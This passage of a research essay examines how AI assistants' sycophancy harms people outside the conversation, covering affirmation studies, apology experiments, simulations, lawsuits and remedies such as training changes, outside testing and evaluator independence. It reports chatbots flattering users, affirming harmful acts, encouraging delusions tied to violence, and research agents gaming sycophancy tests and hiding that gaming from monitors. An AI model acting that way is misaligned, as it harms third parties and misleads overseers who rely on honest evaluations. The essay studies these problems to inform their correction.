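| Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% (the researchers chose posts whose top comment blamed the writer) | 51% |
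| Statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | No human replies | 47% |

The study's best-known finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. On the advice requests, people did so 39 per cent of the time, so a literal reading would put the models at about 58 per cent. They actually averaged 87 per cent, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the gaps in percentage points, from 38 for the lowest model to 55 for the highest. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets of messages. If so, it is in percentage points, and one of the three results isn't a comparison with people.

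So the 49 per cent figure understates the gap on advice requests. But the 39 and 87 per cent figures cover only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, and most replies did neither. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts needed to calculate the shares of all replies to the advice requests.

| | Approved | Disapproved | Took no explicit side |
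|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The 11 models together | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved twice as often as people did. They disapproved in one reply in 30, compared with about one in five for people. The difference in disapproval probably matters more to outsiders, because the sister's best hope is that somebody tells her brother he behaved badly.

The human replies came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, and may be harsher than what a friend would say. One commenter told a user who had grown close to a younger colleague, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Most friends would probably have said something between that and Claude's reply, which praised the user's integrity.

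The result for harmful acts needs the same correction. The models approved in 47 per cent of the replies that took a side, but these approvals made up only about 10 per cent of all their replies. Some of the statements concerned self-harm or other risks to the user alone. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. A user who mentions that he plans to lie to his employer, and gets help with the wording but no criticism, may well conclude that the lie is fine.

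The Reddit result doesn't show clearly whether the models were flattering the writer or judging poorly. They had to choose between two verdicts, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. Because the researchers used only posts where the top comment blamed the writer, every disagreement with Reddit counted as undue affirmation. To separate flattery from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the same models blamed writers whom Reddit had cleared. When the models could reply freely, the average rose to 56 per cent, which is also close to chance. Rates varied widely between models, from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, according to The Decoder. The advice requests are therefore better evidence that assistants lean towards the user, though whether the assistant was flattering or guessing makes little difference to the person the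 writer wronged.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In one post, the writer had announced his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives.

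Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The willingness rating combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing their own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right (flattering reply compared with critical reply) | Willingness to repair |
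|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest for real quarrels, which are the ones that matter to outsiders. The fall in those cases was 10 per cent, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. People probably hold firmer views about their own lives than about a stranger's, so a chatbot can't change their minds as much.

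Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply from the assistant, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody received the messages.

Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The researchers suggest this may be why users became less willing to make amends. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary attention to the other person separately from flattery.

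Neither a machine-like tone nor telling users that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement. Participants trusted the flattering version more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher and its moral integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher than the critical version's. Some praised the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased, but about as many said this of the critical one, so users seem to have had little sense of which chatbot was taking a side.

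### What the comparison leaves out

These experiments had no comparison group that received a neutral reply or no reply. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of undue praise and automatic blame. If the two effects were the same size, flattery would account for only half of the fall in willingness to repair.

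The researchers had also deliberately chosen real quarrels in which either side might be right. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and the critical chatbot would have misled them. An honest adviser would have blamed some participants, supported others, and told many that it had heard only one side.

However, the flattering chatbot resembled commercial assistants much more closely than the critical one did. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users' actions at rates close to the flattering version's. The experiment is good evidence that people would be more willing to make amends if assistants were much more critical, but weaker evidence that today's assistants make people less willing than they would be with no advice.

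*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which studied choices in 30 tasks, gives some reason to doubt that. It reports that an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT had depolarising effects, meaning roughly that people's choices became less extreme, even though the chatbot was sycophantic on average. An assistant can lean towards the user and still mention considerations he had overlooked. This may not carry over to quarrels, where the flattering replies tended to leave out the other person.

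Cheng and colleagues also asked users only about their intentions, right after the conversation. They didn't contact the other person in the quarrel, so nobody knows whether the sister got an apology, or what it would have been worth to her. A user who feels sure of himself that evening may still call her the next morning. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites experiments by Rathje and others in which flattery's effects on users, more extreme attitudes and overconfidence, persisted for at least a week. That finding is about users' opinions, though, and doesn't show how long flattery affects a family quarrel, which can go on for years.

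### Can a careful user still mislead her friends?

A flattered user may also harm people by passing on what she now believes. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a friend to the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which a user learns about a true claim only from a chatbot. The user talks with the chatbot for 50 rounds, then with her friend for ten.

1. The user reports one fact to her friend. If she is certain that the claim is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the fact supports it. If she is undecided, the chance is 50 per cent, and if she is certain that the claim is false, it is 40 per cent.
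2. The friend takes the fact as an honest observation of the world. She multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 1.5.

Konigsberg simulates a user who talks to a flattering chatbot and measures how much less confident the user's friend is in the truth, on average, than she would have been if the chatbot had been impartial. The user and the friend don't flatter each other. The simulations covered 120,465 runs, some with users who took the chatbot at its word and some with users who knew it might flatter them.

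| Share of the chatbot's replies that flatter | Friend's loss of confidence, unwarned user | Friend's loss of confidence, warned user |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 100% | 11.4 points | 9.8 points |

The warning protected users themselves almost completely. When 80 per cent of replies were flattering, 44.5 per cent of unwarned users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 0.2 per cent of warned users. Yet by this measure a warned user harmed her friend 85 to 95 per cent as much as an unwarned one did. Konigsberg compares the warned user to somebody who spreads a disease without showing symptoms. On Konigsberg's account, a friend can discount wild claims but accepts a moderate view that is slightly wrong.

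That explanation can't account for the numbers, because the friend in the model never discounts what she is told. She treats every speaker as an ordinary honest informant, however wild the claims.

Konigsberg's definition of harm also raises a doubt. The model's setup defines it as the expected absolute difference between the friend's final belief after a flattering chatbot and after an impartial one. This measure would be above zero even if flattery did nothing, because luck alone makes two conversations turn out differently. If one friend ends up 69 per cent confident and another 31 per cent, the absolute difference is 38 points, whether or not either chatbot was biased. But the simulations and the proofs use the difference between average beliefs, in which lucky and unlucky conversations cancel out, so the losses in the table have a direction and don't come from this flaw.

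The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. If a chatbot flatters in every reply and can invent facts, its replies depend only on the user's opinion, so they contain no information about the truth. The users start out undecided, and as many of them drift towards the truth as away from it. If the friend starts out undecided too, her average confidence after the conversation is still 50 per cent.

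| What the user did first | What she then believes | Friend's average confidence in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an impartial chatbot | Usually the truth | About 61% |
| Talked to a constant flatterer, unwarned | About half are sure of the truth and half of the falsehood | 50% |
| Talked to a constant flatterer, warned | Rarely sure of either | 50% |
| Never used a chatbot | Undecided | 50% |

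So the loss of about 11 points is what the friend would have learned from somebody who had talked to a better chatbot, not a push towards the falsehood. The warned user has realised that her source is worthless and has nothing useful to pass on, so her friend is no worse off than if the user had never used the chatbot.

Unwarned users do some harm that the average doesn't show. Friends of unwarned users who are sure of the falsehood end up only about 35 per cent confident in the truth. On a rough calculation with the same settings, about 9 in 100 friends of unwarned users become more than 90 per cent sure of the falsehood, compared with 5 or 6 in 100 friends of users who stay undecided. Even that smaller figure comes from an odd feature of the model, in which an undecided user still reports ten facts, in effect by tossing a coin, and her friend takes each one as evidence. A real person who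 distrusted her chatbot could say that she didn't know.

When the chatbot flattered constantly, limiting it to true statements cut the friend's loss to 1.6 points. This fits the same explanation, because selected truths still carry some information. When users were also warned, the simulations showed no detectable loss.

Konigsberg says the model doesn't estimate how large the effect is among real people, who don't reason like ideal statisticians. The model does identify a harm, since people rely on well-informed friends and a flattering assistant leaves them with fewer. But it doesn't show that careful users spread bias.

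### Violence and broken families

Some people outside the conversation may have suffered much worse harm than a missing apology. Konigsberg summarises a study by Jared Moore and others, which examined the chat logs of 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Some users told the chatbot they intended to hurt other people, and some lost their families. One user came to believe that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot encouraged this belief. He then attempted violence against the company's employees.

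Those employees had no part in the conversation and no reason to expect an attack. The researchers studied people who had already reported harm, so we can't tell from the logs how often conversations end this way. We also can't tell what the same people would have done without a chatbot.

In one of two similar lawsuits against OpenAI, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

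The other suit, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's false belief that her husband abused her and meant to leave her with nothing in a divorce. The chatbot then allegedly drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. The suit accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety.

These are allegations, and only some of them involve flattery. Confirming a user's false belief about her husband because she wants it confirmed would be flattery with an obvious victim. Helping to plan a killing is a different failure, which could happen with an assistant that never flatters anyone. A court could therefore hold OpenAI liable without deciding anything about flattery, or clear it because of the law on duties to warn.

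The North Carolina case also shows why contradicting users more often wouldn't fully solve the problem. A woman whose husband was abusive might describe him in much the same words, and an assistant that doubted her could put her in danger. The assistant can't tell from her account alone whether he is abusive, but it can take her fear seriously and help her stay safe without affirming everything she believes about him.

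### Documents that other people rely on

A user can also show the assistant's verdict to other people. For example, a man raising money for a café might ask an assistant to assess his business plan, then attach its favourable report to a letter to investors. As with an issuer-paid bond rating, the person who chose the assessor gains if the verdict is generous, and the investors bear most of the loss if it's wrong.

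Job references, product reviews and insurance claims can work in the same way, though not every glowing document is flattery. An assistant that writes an enthusiastic reference at a manager's request is following an instruction, and the judgement is the manager's. Employers also know that references are usually kind. The danger is greater when the document looks like an independent opinion. A householder might ask an assistant to estimate the damage from a burst pipe, hint at the figure he hopes for, and send the result to his insurer as a neutral valuation.

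An assistant also makes it easy to keep asking for assessments until one is favourable. In the earlier example of the ratings market, an honest agency had a 10 per cent chance of rating a bad investment as good by mistake. A user can ask an assistant for ten assessments in a few minutes and keep the best. With the same error rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistaken pass would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even without flattery. Repeated answers from the same model probably share many of their errors, so the real figure should be lower. But the user can also reword the request each time, and the reader never sees the discarded answers.

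Some of the harmful statements in Cheng and colleagues' study involve documents meant for other readers. In one, a university had asked the writer for more paperwork, and the writer had considered pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work and sending it. The researchers classed 317 statements as illegal acts and 482 as deception or manipulation. But their 47 per cent figure covers all 20 categories, and it measures whether a model approved of an act, not whether it would write the false document. It doesn't measure how many flattering documents reach a reader or what those readers lose.

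Readers can protect themselves better here than the sister could, because they see the document. If they distrust a favourable verdict, it is worth nothing to the person who commissioned it, as with bond ratings. That protection fails if readers think a chatbot's opinion is impartial. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. They were users judging advice about themselves, but an investor who thinks software is neutral could easily make the same mistake.

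### When the harm comes back to the user

It may seem wrong to count a quarrel as harm to others, because it harms the user too. If the man never apologises, he and his sister both lose the relationship. People who hurt friends and relatives often hurt themselves in this way, so users might have good reason to reject an assistant that damages their relationships.

This is partly right, and the arithmetic used for consultants and rating agencies shows where it holds. A user keeps a flattering assistant when his benefit from the flattery exceeds *q* × *h*. The example below uses invented numbers, with that benefit set at 10 and the total harm, *h*, at 100.

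| Quarrel | User's share of the harm (*h*) | Chance that he traces it (*q*) | *q* × *h* | Does he keep the flatterer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With his sister, cause unclear | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |
| With his sister, cause clear | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | No |
| With a stranger, cause clear | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

When a user bears half the harm from flattering advice about a quarrel with his sister, the case is more like a consultant's bad advice, which harms the client who paid for it, than an inflated bond rating, which harms outside investors. Better information could in principle lead him to choose a more candid assistant, which would also benefit his sister.

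Flattery about a quarrel also makes the loss harder to trace. A company that overpays for a rival can see the losses in its accounts, but a man whose sister stops calling has to work out why, and the assistant has already told him he did nothing wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, flattered participants were 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right than those who were criticised. A man who feels that way will probably take his sister's silence as more proof that she is unreasonable, and may go back to the assistant for sympathy.

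His sister's loss is no smaller because he shares it, and she bears it even if he eventually changes his mind. He may switch assistants after three years of silence, but she will have lived through those years too.

A user who harms strangers faces very few consequences from them. In one of the Reddit posts, a visitor to a park without bins had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The top comment explained that parks don't provide bins because they expect people to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". Whoever had to take the bags down wasn't a friend of the visitor, so they couldn't respond by ending a friendship.

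## Which remedies from older advice markets would work for AI assistants?

A remedy that relies on users to abandon a flattering assistant protects outsiders only when the flattery also harms users enough to make them want to leave. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed AI versions of most of the older remedies and tried a few, usually to protect users or to prevent catastrophes.

### Warnings and instructions

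A warning about flattery raises *q*, the chance that a user traces a loss to the advice. That can help a woman about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. It does less for a man who wants support against his sister, because he may know the assistant flatters people and enjoy it anyway. Simulated users who knew about the flattery mostly avoided false beliefs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, real people were swayed just as much when they knew a reply came from an AI, though knowing this is a much weaker warning than one about flattery.

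Users can also tell an assistant not to flatter them. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much a model's agreement shifts when the wording of a question leans one way or the other. Across six models, an instruction to avoid sycophancy helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

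The second method resembles the old precaution of hiding a client's opinion from the adviser. A man could use it himself by describing the quarrel as if he were his sister, but he would do so only if he wanted the truth. Outsiders would be safer if developers built the step into every reply.

### A different judge

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under a system that stopped the plants they audited from choosing them. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is to stop using users' approval to score its replies in training. A neutral panel could score them instead, or raters could score each reply as if they were the other party to the user's dispute.

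Going by the arithmetic of preference training, a fairly small change could be enough. Suppose, as before, that 60 per cent of ordinary labellers prefer the reply telling the man he was right to leave his sister out of the holiday. Suppose also that only 20 per cent of people who imagine themselves in her place prefer it. The assistant flatters 30 per cent of the time before this training, and the strength of training (*β*) is 5.

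| Share of labels from people in the sister's place | Labels favouring the flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 76% |
| 10% | 56% | 59% |
| 25% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and the remedy has a flaw. People in the sister's place would probably favour the critical reply even if she had stolen from him and he had good reason to leave her out. A neutral panel should be fairer, although it would still hear only his side.

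Nobody seems to have published a training experiment with either kind of judge. The closest evidence is Meta's comparison of three sets of human choices, in which the preference for undeserved agreement depended on who was choosing.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) proposes that independent professionals set the standards for good replies on sensitive topics and that automated systems apply them. It argues that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products and that regulators rarely have the expertise to write the criteria. For family quarrels, the professionals might be mediators, who are used to hearing one side at a time.

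A new judge may come too late in training, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly documented families of models through each stage of training. It found that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns from a large collection of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example replies. Both stages come before labellers compare any replies. The paper argues that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions.

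*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of models from five families and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent after pre-training but present in every version that had gone through later training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

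The two studies are compatible, since example replies could teach a model to yield to users before any labeller sees its output. If so, developers would need to change the examples as well as who judges the replies. Users' approval can still make the problem worse, as OpenAI's April 2025 update suggests.

### Training against flattery

Several newer methods don't rely on human approval. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one that starts with a multiple-choice question and the model's own answer to it. The researchers add a line in which the user says he prefers a wrong answer, then train the model to reply as it did without that line, so that the user's opinion doesn't change the answer.

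This works only if the original answer was good. A model that is already too kind may learn to be too kind more consistently. A quarrel also has no neutral version to start from, because removing every sign of the man's opinion would remove most of his story.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training score into five parts: resisting pressure, keeping to the supplied context, holding a consistent position, not agreeing for its own sake, and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. On an outside test in which users hinted at an answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points, although the training included no such hints.

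AI agents can now find such methods largely by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. One fault was sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

1. The agents read a survey of earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
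2. A separate monitor checked the code for cheating, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate system scored the result on several tests and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

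Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

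The full system partly reduced sycophancy. In the runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures, it closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten faults together. That version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released.

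Almost all of this work concerns questions with right answers. A model that stops agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5 may still tell a man that his sister deserved how he treated her. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a model trained to resist users may also resist them when they are right. Such a model would dismiss a user with a real grievance.

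Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people like the corrected models less, and their capability tests and audits couldn't have shown it. People may like them less, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats preferred the flattering replies and many ChatGPT users fought to keep GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If the link also runs the other way, removing the flattery may remove some of the warmth. Nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable, and a developer could test for it by giving real users versions with and without the correction.

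### Outside tests

A back-check in Gujarat meant measuring the same chimney again. An outside body could similarly test an assistant by sending it questions from ordinary accounts without telling the developer. For a quarrel between a brother and sister, it could give the assistant the same facts twice, once with each sibling asking, and it wouldn't need to know who was right. If the assistant sided with the asker 70 per cent of the time, its support for the brother would fall from 70 per cent when he asked to 30 per cent when his sister did. Since the facts are the same, the 40-point difference would be due to who was asking.

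Researchers already test public models in similar ways, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. These tests protect outsiders as well as users if they include disputes, and researchers can run them without the developer's help. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also points out that special treatment for testers would defeat the purpose of some tests.

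Once a test is published, people soon start optimizing for it. Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and ten of those involved training data that copied a test's format. One agent wrote that sycophancy tests plant a wrong belief in the question, and it planned to disguise its use of this technique as something more general. A commercial developer could be tempted to do the same, so the test questions would have to stay secret and change often.

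Most formal outside testing covers dangers other than flattery. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with access to private information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that these tests covered difficult, high-stakes simulations "rather than ordinary use cases". Asking for advice about a quarrel over a family holiday is an ordinary use case.

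### Making developers pay

Liability could work like a pollution tax on AI developers, if the people who bear the losses can sue and win.

Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other AI companies in December 2025 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), they called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users, and argued that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and not to sell defective products. Inside Investigator reported that the attorneys general threatened civil and criminal action.

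The incidents behind the letter harmed outsiders too. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists domestic violence and a murder-suicide in which a man's mother died. A duty to warn users would do little for victims like her. Defective-product claims could help outsiders more, because many American states let injured bystanders sue over a dangerous product. Courts have not settled whether such claims cover a chatbot's replies, and the suits against OpenAI over deaths and violence are still open.

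California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes its purpose as protecting users, especially minors, from being misled about what they are talking to and from harmful content. The right to sue is broader, since any person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

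That wording doesn't limit claims to users, so a relative might be able to bring one. But the injury must come from a violation of the law's rules, which cover disclosure, safety protocols and reporting. A chatbot could follow all of them and still tell every user that he was right. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular independent audits with a public summary. The enacted law relies instead on annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

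Several states passed laws in 2026 about outside checks on AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

| Measure | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter (December 2025) | Creates no new duty, but warns companies about existing law | Users, especially children |
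| California SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Requires disclosure, safety protocols and, from July 2027, annual reports | Users, especially minors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved verifiers | Risks that the state defines |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Catastrophes |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets the state approve independent verifiers, but obliges nobody to use them | Safety and risk in general |

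None of these measures seems aimed at everyday flattery that harms somebody else, and private lawsuits are unlikely to deter it. A family can sue over a death, but a court won't usually award the sister damages for not getting an apology, and she would first have to learn that the conversation took place. Liability could therefore push developers to prevent the worst cases but not milder flattery.

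### Who chooses the evaluators?

Outside testing has the same problem as auditing when the auditor depends on the company it audits. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluations of leading models mostly happen when developers invite or pay for them. They compare this with issuer-paid credit ratings before 2008.

Anthropic has agreed with part of this criticism. In September 2026 it announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

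Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, accepts no payment for a six-week project starting in December 2026 at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace, approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of private information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

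An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't finalised what access it will have. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise it. There are also very few leading developers, which may make a reputation for leniency more valuable, judging by Frenkel's model of the ratings market.

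OpenAI's pilot has safeguards against this. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four evaluators. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary project but says it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than that promise.

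Six staff from the non-profit METR have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't independent enough, because Anthropic can withdraw its access and some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees. METR discloses those ties, which helps readers judge its reports but doesn't remove any bias that comes from evaluating friends.

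Developers have a reasonable case for cooperating on these terms. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators inside the company can examine that material and publish their conclusions. They also need expertise that few people have, and Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that accepting credible scrutiny may improve a developer's reputation. It also suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication. That would make the scrutiny much less credible, because the developer could cancel the audit after seeing an unfavorable draft, much as an issuer can buy only good ratings.

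Kalkar and colleagues propose making companies pay into a fund. An independent administrator would choose qualified evaluators by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't pick a replacement. The Gujarat experiment is a useful comparison.

| Feature tested in Gujarat | OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
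|---|---|---|
| The audited firm doesn't choose its auditor | No, OpenAI agrees to the evaluator and approves its staff | Yes |
| Money comes from a central pool | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Yes |
| Somebody else repeats the measurements | Not part of the published terms | Sometimes, with money set aside for repeat tests |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No fee | No, but poor work can cost an evaluator future assignments |

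Nobody has tried the proposal, and the evidence from Gujarat concerns smoke and wastewater, which are easier to measure than a model's character. Brundage and colleagues list similar options, including industry levies and payment by insurers, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

The new state laws don't clearly solve the problem either. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers, but it names no body to approve or assign them, so developers can apparently still choose their own. In Connecticut, companies that pass a voluntary assessment can use it as "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. That could make a lenient assessment valuable even if the public distrusts it, just as an inflated private rating lets an insurer hold less capital even if no investor believes the rating.

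### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers already turn down business that would harm outsiders. Their assistants refuse to help with threats, fraud and attacks, though some users would pay for that help. Developers have legal and reputational reasons to refuse, as well as their own published rules. Users can sometimes get round the refusals by disguising their requests, but Chen and colleagues list this among the faults to correct, and developers work hard to prevent it.

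Developers also depend less on any one customer. A rating agency could lose a large share of its income by offending one of the few banks that arranged mortgage securities. OpenAI loses almost nothing if one man leaves because ChatGPT defended his sister. It has to worry only if candour puts off many users at once, and it can afford to lose some customers to protect other people.

Refusals mostly protect people when the request looks dangerous. If a man asks whether he treated his sister fairly, refusing to answer would help neither of them. Whether an answer helps her depends on how candid it is.
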